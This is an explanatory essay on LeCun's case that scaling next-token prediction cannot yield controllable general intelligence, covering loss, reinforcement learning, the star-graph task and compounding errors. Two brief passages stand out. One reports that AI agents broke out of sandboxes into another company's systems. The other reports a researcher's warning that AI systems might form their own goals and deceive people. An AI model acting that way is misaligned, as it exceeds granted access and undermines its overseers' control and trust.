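# Can Scaling Next-Token Prediction Produce Controllable General Intelligence?

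## How language models are trained, and the case against scaling them

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are each built on such a model. The model gets most of its knowledge from repeatedly predicting the next piece of text across much of the public internet. Developers have improved these systems largely by scaling, which means increasing the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power while keeping the method much the same.

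Researchers disagree about whether scaling can produce a machine with general intelligence, one that can do the full range of mental work people do. They also disagree about whether such a machine would be controllable, meaning it would reliably do what its operators intend, stay within set limits and accept correction. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the most prominent researcher who answers no to both questions.

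### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "kettle" is usually one token, while a rare word takes several. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token on its list a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form a probability distribution over the next token. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and a Google executive, explains that this works for language because the number of possible words is finite, so a model can assign a probability to each even though nobody can say exactly which will follow.

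The training loss measures how badly the model predicted. The training text itself shows which token really came next, so the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to that token and takes minus its logarithm. The loss is the average over all N positions in the text:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the true first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the true second token after seeing the first, and so on. Take the three-word text "the kettle boiled", count each word as one token, and suppose the model produced these (invented) probabilities:

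| True next token | Text before it | Probability given | Minus the natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (nothing) | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| kettle | the | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| boiled | the kettle | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The last column adds up to 8.52, and the loss on this text is a third of that, 2.84. "Kettle" adds the most to the loss because the model gave it the lowest probability. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model does this on ordinary text, because a sentence can often continue in several equally good ways. Here, "the kettle whistled" would have been just as good.

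In training, an algorithm calculates which way to adjust each weight to lower the loss, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats the process on more text. If an adjustment raises the probability of "boiled" from 0.20 to 0.40, its entry drops to 0.92 and the loss to 2.61. Raising the probability to 1 would sharply increase the loss on texts that continue "the kettle" in other ways. Over many texts, the loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, and "not a table of canned completions".

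To generate text, the system picks one token from the model's probability distribution, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text so far and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called autoregressive generation. Each token the system picks becomes part of the input for everything after it, and one of LeCun's arguments depends on this.

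### From base model to agent

Pre-training, the first and longest phase, trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) puts the typical amount at 30 trillion tokens, or about 20 trillion words, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. The result is a base model, which developers have trained only to continue text. If it is given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since many pages on the internet are lists of questions.

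Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first collect examples of instructions with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. Next, the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. This second step is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. Lin stresses that both steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model.

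Some tasks do not need a human rater. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, and a proof checker can check a mathematical proof line by line. Developers call such a check a verifier, and they use verifiers to score a model's attempts at enormous numbers of problems. Models trained this way usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reinforcement learning makes chains that end in answers that pass the verifier more likely.

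Finally, developers deploy the trained model, often as an agent, which is a model run in a loop. Software treats some of the model's output as actions, such as database queries or commands to run programs, and feeds the results back in as new text. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout. Lin notes that such a loop can act as a decision-making controller even though each call to the model is still a next-token prediction.

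"Next-token prediction" can mean two things, and people in this dispute switch between them. It can mean the training task, which covers all of pre-training but not reinforcement learning. It can also mean producing output one token at a time, which both the base model and the finished agent do. An objection to learning from text is about the training task, while an objection that errors accumulate is about how the model produces output.

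### How the dispute arose

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks that all these systems use, and he spent twelve years leading AI research at Meta. In June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, he asked in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do, and how they could learn to reason and plan. He proposed a different architecture built around a world model, an internal representation that a system uses to predict how a situation will develop. In an interview about the paper, ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said more bluntly that most approaches to AI at the time would never lead to true intelligence.

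ChatGPT came out that November, and language models became the centre of the industry. From 2023, LeCun included a slide in his lectures declaring autoregressive models "doomed". The version he showed at Harvard in March 2024 (LeCun 2024, *Objective-Driven AI*) contains almost the whole case against them. He argued that nobody can make the models factual or non-toxic, that they "are not controllable", and that this can't be fixed without a major redesign. In the same slides, he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools such as calculators among the things the models are not good for.

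LeCun continued to criticize scaling through 2025. In a May interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). At New York University in September, he showed the "doomed" slide again, with a new note that the error formula assumes independent errors, as reproduced by PPC Land. In October, he told an audience in Seoul that existing language models would be obsolete within five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun*. In November, he announced that he would leave Meta. He later explained on stage in Paris that Meta had focused on catching up on language models in the belief that scale alone would deliver human-level AI, which he doubted, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). He raised a reported one billion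 dollars for AMI Labs, a company that builds world models.

The case has changed since then. In the Brown lecture of April 2026, LeCun left out the word "doomed" and the error formula, and he accepted much that the Harvard slides had denied. He now asks why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. Back in Seoul in October 2026, he acknowledged that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is far harder to predict, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Later that month he and Randall Balestriero released a study that, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, compares a small model with a language model 660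 times its size and finds that the small one forms the better picture of the world. At the end of November he was still saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, as IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the claims in these papers, lectures and interviews form an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

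1. Errors multiply with length. A model commits itself one token at a time. If each token carries a small chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is, on LeCun's slide, (1 − e)ⁿ, which heads towards zero as answers get longer.

2. Language models do not truly reason or plan. The network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and in a September 2026 keynote that 雷峰网 published as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun said that no reasoning or thinking happens inside the network while it produces one. To plan, as he uses the word, is to imagine several courses of action, predict the outcome of each with a world model, and search for the one that achieves the task. Agents built on language models, on the Brown slides, go straight from the situation to an action with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". He counts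 the chain of thought as a way of making up for the lack. Systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best do search, he told Manyika, but he no longer counts them as pure language models.

3. Text is too poor a source about the world. Most human and animal knowledge, LeCun holds, is not verbal. By his arithmetic a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes, some 10¹⁴, as there are in all the text that trains a large model, and the child's data are about how objects move and fall. Nor does the method carry over easily from words to cameras and sensors, because the next frame of a video, unlike the next word, has no finite list of possibilities. For real signals of that kind, he said in July 2026, language models are "completely useless, essentially"; French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* has the quotation.

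4. The models have no explicit goals. A language model behaves as it does because it imitates its training text and because post-training has adjusted the imitation. Nowhere in it can an operator write down an objective, or a limit, that the system must then satisfy each time it acts. Post-training can't fill the gap, because the supply of possible questions is infinite: developers tune the model for common ones, LeCun argues, and a long tail remains on which a system that had looked very clever suddenly produces nonsense. He wants behaviour driven by objectives, and systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

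5. Therefore scaling will give neither general intelligence nor control. Each of the four faults lies in the method, and scaling keeps the method.

LeCun rejects the phrase "general intelligence" because human intelligence is itself specialised, and he prefers to speak of human-level AI. He measures intelligence by how well a system handles a new task with little or no training for it, so he gives little weight to how many skills it has already mastered. He has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people, but he disagrees that scaling language models will achieve this.

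The premises about reasoning and about text concern ability, meaning what a language model could ever do. The premise about goals concerns control. The premise about errors concerns both, since one wrong token may lead to a false statement or a harmful action. A model could have either ability or control without the other. If language models can learn to reason and to understand the world from text, but nobody can give them dependable goals and limits, scaling leads to a very capable machine that its operators can't control. If they can't learn those things but post-training keeps them under control, scaling leads to a useful tool that follows instructions but never reaches the human level.

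LeCun is calm about the danger largely because he doubts the models' abilities. In a debate covered by The Decoder, he argued that language models can't plan intelligently and so pose no existential threat at present. When agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off computers that should have contained them. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

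### The other side

Adam Brown, a physicist and researcher at Google DeepMind, opposed LeCun in that debate and was more optimistic about what the models could do. He compared next-token prediction to biological evolution, in which a simple rule, "leave more offspring", produced great complexity when applied at sufficient scale. He also pointed out that models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and he saw no sign that progress was levelling off. Brown was more worried about risk than LeCun, and warned that AI systems might develop their own goals and deceive people.

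Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are both deeply worried about the dangers of AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has publicly warned that AI could be catastrophic, and LeCun told Forlini that he thinks Amodei is "completely deluded". When the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, drew the opposite lesson to LeCun's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky said the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

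LeCun's best-known ally is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for over a decade that statistical prediction imitates the patterns of language without grasping cause or logic. Marcus would combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that general intelligence had arrived, arguing that it would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the work.

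## What predicting text can teach, and what reinforcement learning adds

An ordinary base model is trained to predict the next token, and it generates text by doing so repeatedly. It doesn't follow that the network's computation must be shallow, like recalling which words tend to follow which. People who object that a language model "only predicts the next token" are adding that claim about computation to the facts about training and output.

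Two models can both be next-token predictors when one has learned to solve a problem and the other only guesses. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained models on a puzzle that describes a set of numbered points, with several separate arms leading out from a start point. The model has to write down the one path that ends at a given goal. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to pick an arm at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so that the path ran from the goal back to the start, even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle, although the training objective was the same and the models still wrote one token at a time.

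### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text is a different task from writing it, so a system trained on human text is not limited to imitating the people who wrote it. For example, a chemist who types up the result of an experiment only has to copy a reading off an instrument. A model that assigns that number a high probability in advance has to know something about how the experiment would turn out, which the chemist may not have known until it was over.

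Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a cleaner example. Suppose the training text contains sentences such as "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", followed by the factors. Anyone can easily produce such sentences by choosing two primes, multiplying them, and writing the product before the factors. But the predictor is given the product first and has to factor it, which is thought to be infeasible for any practical computer when the primes are large and random.

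So the training task doesn't limit a model to the writers' ability, but training may still not take the model beyond it. Cao and Vempala also show that, if factoring is as hard as people believe, an autoregressive model must fail on these sentences once the numbers are large enough. And because the loss is averaged over all tokens, a model that predicts ordinary text very well can have a low loss while missing nearly all of the rare tokens that would take superhuman insight to predict.

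### From single tokens to whole documents

The standard theoretical defence of next-token prediction is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_n) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(x_n given x₁, …, x_{n−1})

With the invented numbers for "the kettle boiled", multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0002. The negative natural log of 0.0002 is 8.52, which is the sum of the three tokens' losses. Lowering the loss on single tokens is therefore the same as lowering the loss on whole documents. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would generate every document as often as it really occurs, including any plan, plot or proof that runs through it. But real models don't predict perfectly, so this result doesn't cover them.

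Cao and Vempala's main theorem covers imperfect models. It considers a test program that reads the opening of a real document and then the next k tokens, which come either from that document or from the model, and flags the text if it spots a flaw. The test's advantage, α, is how much more often it flags the model's text than the real text. Any test with advantage α can be used to improve the model. Multiplying the probability of each flagged continuation by e^(−α), then rescaling so that the probabilities still add up to 1, lowers the next-token loss by at least α²/(4k). So if even a slightly larger model can't lower the loss by that much, no such test exists, and the model's text passes for real within any stretch of k tokens. This holds without anyone having to know the possible tests or build them into the training.

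Cao and Vempala proved the theorem for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots. They assume that training finds the lowest loss a network of a given size can reach. For α = 0.1 and k = 100 the guaranteed improvement is only 0.000025, so training has to come very close to that minimum. The tests must be programs of limited size, and the openings must come from the same kind of text as the training data. The network's size grows modestly with k, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially. A model whose output nobody can tell apart from its training text also reproduces the mistakes in that text.

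### Being able to express a computation is not learning it

A network does a fixed amount of work for each token, which is one of LeCun's reasons for saying that it doesn't reason. But it can do more work by generating more tokens. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) proved that a language model whose output feeds back into its input can run any algorithm, as long as its text can grow without limit. They used a computing scheme from 1963 that repeatedly reads two symbols from one end of a string and adds one or two at the other. A table of 1,857 such rules is enough to simulate any computer, and they found a prompt that made Llama 4, a model with downloadable weights, apply all 1,857 correctly.

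They then did the same with networks whose weights were random. They trained only a translator between the symbols and the network's inputs and outputs, and above a certain size, the untrained networks could execute the full table too. Nobody would say a random network reasons, so universality can't be evidence that a trained model does, though it does refute the claim that producing tokens one by one makes reasoning impossible. The researchers think training adds "programmability", meaning that people can get the computation they want by asking in ordinary language.

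Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) show in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that a single artificial neuron, which does little more than add up weighted inputs, can simulate any circuit of s gates in a number of steps proportional to s², as long as each output is added to the input for the next step. More usefully, they prove that an algorithm can find the right weights efficiently if the training examples show every intermediate step. If the examples show only questions and final answers, then under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can find the weights in general. The same neuron can compute the same function in both cases, so the difference in difficulty comes from whether the training data include the intermediate steps.

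### The star-graph task

The path puzzle is a concrete failure that illustrates that gap, and it is the strongest theoretical objection to next-token training so far. Suppose two paths leave point 5: 5→8→2→9 and 5→1→7→4. The prompt lists the six links in shuffled order and gives 5 as the start and 4 as the goal, so the correct answer is 5, 1, 7, 4. In training, the model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens.

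| True next token | Answer so far | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Trace back from 4 to 7, and from 7 to 1 |
| 7 | 5, 1 | Find the link that starts at 1 |
| 4 | 5, 1, 7 | Find the link that starts at 7 |

Only the choice of 1 requires looking ahead. After that, the training text already shows which arm is right, and a model can fit the rest by looking up one link at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The model learns the cheat early in training, and from then on it learns nothing about finding paths from the tokens after 1.

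The model must therefore learn the whole method from a single token. If it has learned to trace back only one step out of two, it still lands on an unrelated point and does no better than chance, so small changes to the weights bring no improvement that training could build on. If the network has C candidate operations for each of the l steps in a path, only one of the C^l combinations works. With ten candidates and four steps, that is one in ten thousand.

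The experiments confirmed this. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 examples until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models were right about one time in d, where d is the number of arms, which is no better than picking an arm at random. When the researchers forced a model to take a random first step, it followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not it was the right one.

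The objection here is that the model never learned to make the one choice that counts. This is different from the objection that errors multiply with length, because in that case the model is nearly right at each step, and a checker that lets it back up could correct the answer.

Later work has largely fixed the problem without changing how models produce output. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, then had them write one token at a time as usual. On puzzles with two arms of five points, accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training, however much data they added. Training models to predict just two tokens ahead raised it to 100% with half a million examples. In a simplified network, they found that the first layer picked out the goal and the second found the point that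 leads to it, so the model was working backward from the goal before writing its first step. Gains on other tasks varied widely. On a standard logic problem, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens ahead, but on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes another fix, which is to train the network to also predict its next internal state. This method solved nearly every star graph in every layout tested. Developers of large models have begun to use such objectives too. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, learned to predict several tokens ahead, according to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025).

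Bachmann and Nagarajan also point to another solution. The first step is hard because the model has to do the backward trace without writing it down. If it could write "4, 7, 1, 5" as working before its answer, each token would require only a simple lookup. Models can learn to do this from text that shows its working, but most text doesn't, and a model trained purely to predict will usually leave it out too.

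### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning on verified answers changes what training rewards. The developer gives the model a problem and lets it write, say, eight complete attempts. A verifier then scores each attempt 1 or 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts models trained to judge answers as verifiers.

The most common recipe, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the formula:

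advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. This is crude because it also reinforces any pointless or mistaken step in a right answer. And if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

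Mathematically the procedure is still close to next-token prediction. It adjusts the same probabilities, but on text that the model wrote itself, and success decides how much each text counts. The model no longer has to match how often people do something. (Whether such rewards also give it goals of its own is a separate question.)

### Why rewards work where prediction stalls

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how this difference can help a model learn, using a task simple enough to analyse completely. The input is a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Flipping any one number flips the answer, so seeing all but one of them gives no information about the answer. It is extremely hard for neural networks to learn to compute the product in a single step, but easy for them to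 learn to multiply the numbers one at a time, writing down each running product.

A fraction p of the training examples showed the running products, and the rest gave only the final answer. With p at a quarter and 50 numbers in the row, the model mastered the long method but wrote out the steps only a quarter of the time, matching its training data, and otherwise guessed. When it always chose the most probable token, it always guessed without writing out the steps, and its accuracy was still 50% after roughly ten million examples.

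The tipping point is at p = 1/3. The long method starts by writing the first number, and a short answer matches that number half the time. After that number, continuing the working has weight p and stopping has weight (1 − p)/2, so stopping is more likely whenever p is below 1/3.

Reinforcement learning increases how often the model uses a method it has already learned, which here is writing a long answer. Long answers are always right, and short ones are right half the time. When p is 0.25, 62.5% of all answers are correct, and long answers make up 40% of those. A model trained on its own correct answers will therefore write long ones 40% of the time after one round, 57% after two and 73% after three, with the odds doubling each round. The first round already takes the model past one third. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after a few training steps, and the answers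 grew from one token to fifty.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama models trained on mixtures of short and long solutions to school and competition mathematics. Their account assumes that the training text already contains correct worked solutions, if only rarely. It therefore explains how a rare good method becomes dominant, but not how a model could discover a method that nobody ever wrote down.

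### Does it create abilities or draw them out?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning does not incentivize reasoning capacity, at least with current methods. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on a single attempt therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

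With one attempt per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on every benchmark. As the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the trained models were drawing on solutions that the base models could already produce, and had lost some of those solutions during training.

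In a clear example from *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a base model solved 14% of a set of graph-colouring puzzles on its first attempt and all of them within 64 attempts. After a long run of reinforcement learning, the model solved all of them on its first attempt.

Other researchers doubt the measure. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that when answers are plain numbers, a model given enough attempts will eventually guess the right one. It proposes counting only problems that a model gets right in some minimum share of its attempts. This concern is weaker for programming, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

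Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the curves but dispute the conclusion drawn from them. They tracked individual problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that a fair number became solvable during training. The total did not show these gains because the model stopped solving other problems. These losses came largely from training too long on problems the model could already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, success on one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes yet, where training can only make failed attempts less likely, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks.

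Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, tried to settle the question with a theorem. In Liu's model, reinforcement learning shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any improvement in first-attempt success must make some problem less likely to be solved. The mathematics is sound and explains why the curves cross, but it can't show that reinforcement learning never creates a strategy, because the model assumes the set is fixed.

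The most informative experiments control what the base model has learned before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems needing two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same length made the models more reliable but didn't expand the range of problems they could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems slightly beyond that range, with 11 to 14 operations, did expand it, including to problems with up to 20 operations. Much harder training problems didn't help, because the models never produced a right answer.

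*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) clarifies that last condition. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: move the first digit to the end, and add three to the first digit. All three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning then did nothing for two of the models. The third improved to 48% because, according to its logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before that training. For one of the models that had not improved, a hundred worked examples of combined operations raised success from zero to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. Reinforcement learning also increased the share of problems this model solved within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%, so it did more than make existing successes more frequent.

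Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose success on hard competition problems had risen from 10% to 19% after reinforcement learning. They let the base model write the answers but swapped in the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered nine tenths of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered a third of it. This looks like strong evidence that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already had, but the base model would not have made the few important choices by itself, since making it stick more closely to its own preferred answers brought no consistent gain on these problems.

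The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can combine known skills into solutions that the base model practically never produced, but only if some attempt succeeds often enough to earn a reward. How far these solutions count as "new" depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. With enough attempts the distinction means little, since even a random string generator would eventually write any given proof. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion weights, and none of the experiments reproduces the training of a leading company's system.

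### Which question current systems can answer

The systems that people argue about in 2026 were trained with both prediction and reinforcement learning, and some of them also learned to predict more than one token ahead. Even small releases combine the two. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. When such a system proves a theorem or runs a software project, its success is evidence about prediction combined with reinforcement learning, and usually with tools as well, so it doesn't show whether prediction alone would have been enough.

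Evidence about prediction alone has to come from base models, and it is mixed. These models can produce many correct solutions, but so rarely that finding them can take hundreds of samples. On the star graph task, plain next-token training can fail to teach a network a method that it is able to learn. Pure next-token prediction may well never reach general intelligence, but no leading developer is relying on it alone. The relevant claim about the systems being built now is that prediction combined with reinforcement learning will also fail, and each of LeCun's premises needs to be tested by whether it supports that claim.

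## Whether errors multiply as the output gets longer

LeCun's argument about errors covers today's agents as well as base models, since both write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, and nothing leads back to it, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For any e above zero, this falls exponentially as n grows. It reaches one half at a length of about 0.69/e.

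| Error rate per token, e | Length at which success falls to one half | Chance that 1,000 tokens are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same algebra to argue that if the length a model can manage is proportional to 1/e, a small gain in accuracy can increase that length greatly. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable length ten times longer. The formula doesn't limit how far e can fall as models improve, so it sets no fixed limit on length. But if the formula describes how a given model errs, there is some length at which that model will nearly always fail.

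### What the formula assumes

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Each fails in ordinary cases, though this does not always make long outputs more reliable than the formula predicts.

The error rate can vary from token to token. When a model rewrites a recipe for four people to serve twelve, it can copy most of the tokens, and nearly all the risk lies in the few quantities it has to multiply. For the same average error rate, this unevenness makes a flawless answer less likely. A hundred steps with a 1% error rate each come out flawless 37% of the time. If 98 of the steps never fail and the other two are coin flips, the average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of a flawless answer drops to 25%. However, anyone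 improving the system then has only two steps to fix.

When errors aren't independent, long answers can do better or worse than the formula predicts. A model adding up expenses may misread the currency on the first receipt and then get every later line wrong for the same reason. Suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong at every step in this way and the other 99 have no errors. The average error rate per step is still 1%, but 99% of answers are correct instead of 37%. But errors can also cause new errors, and then long answers do worse than the formula predicts.

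The assumption that errors are never corrected is the easiest to refute. A model multiplying 17 by 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, giving 398. It might then divide 398 by 17, find that the result isn't a whole number, and correct 58 to 68 and the answer to 408. The chance of a right final answer fell and then rose, which can't happen under the formula. LeCun's conclusion still holds if "correct" means every token in the working is right, but people who ask a model to multiply want the right final answer.

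### A model in which errors get repaired

Miranda suggests testing the formula against a slightly richer model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system that is on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track gets back with probability r. In the long run the moves off must balance the moves back, so the share of time on track multiplied by e equals the share of time off track multiplied by r. This gives

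long-run share of time on track = r/(e + r)

If e is 1% and r is 20%, the share is 0.20/0.21, or 95.2%. A system that starts on track gets close to this share within about twenty steps and stays there.

| Steps, n | Never erred: (1 − e)ⁿ | On track at step n, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95.2% |

After a thousand steps, the model has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of having made no errors, but a better than 95% chance of being on track. The error rate is the same in both columns. A typical run contains nine or ten errors, each lasting about five steps.

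Some tasks allow errors as long as the output is back on track by the end, such as doing a sum or writing a program that its author debugs before anyone else runs it. An agent that pays invoices has to avoid errors throughout, because a payment to the wrong account at step 300 is still wrong at step 1,000. The same applies to a reference work in which every sentence has to be true. A longer book is more likely to contain at least one false sentence, even though the proportion of false sentences doesn't rise with length.

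Most real tasks involve both repairable and unrepairable errors. If one error in a hundred can't be repaired, LeCun's formula still applies, but with an error rate of roughly 0.01% instead of 1%, and a run of 1,000 steps avoids an unrepairable error about 90% of the time. The chance of success still declines exponentially as the run gets longer, but more slowly, because the decline depends only on the rate of unrepairable errors, which has to be measured.

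### What happens when models carry out long tasks

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

When the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, all but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models with 4 to 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the end of turn 15 without an error. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result. This is far above the models' error rate on the first turn, so the error rate must have risen as the task went on.

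To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to include a chosen share of wrong ones. When the record was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, though the largest models almost closed that gap. Accuracy fell further when the record contained mistakes, even in models with more than 200 billion weights. Next-token prediction is the likely explanation, because a text full of wrong sums will probably continue with more wrong sums, and a model trained to continue texts reproduces the pattern.

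This is a better argument than the one on LeCun's slide. It holds that a model's own mistakes lead it into text where mistakes are more likely, so it doesn't require errors to be independent. But it applies mainly to models that only imitate. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may shift a model from continuing the text toward getting the task right, or deleting the model's earlier reasoning before each new turn may help. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, while telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

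The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their reasoning, none of the large models they tried managed more than six. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate and never corrected them, its result would mean about one error in ten thousand additions. These models date from 2025. Addition is also an easy case, because a model can regroup the numbers and sum each group separately.

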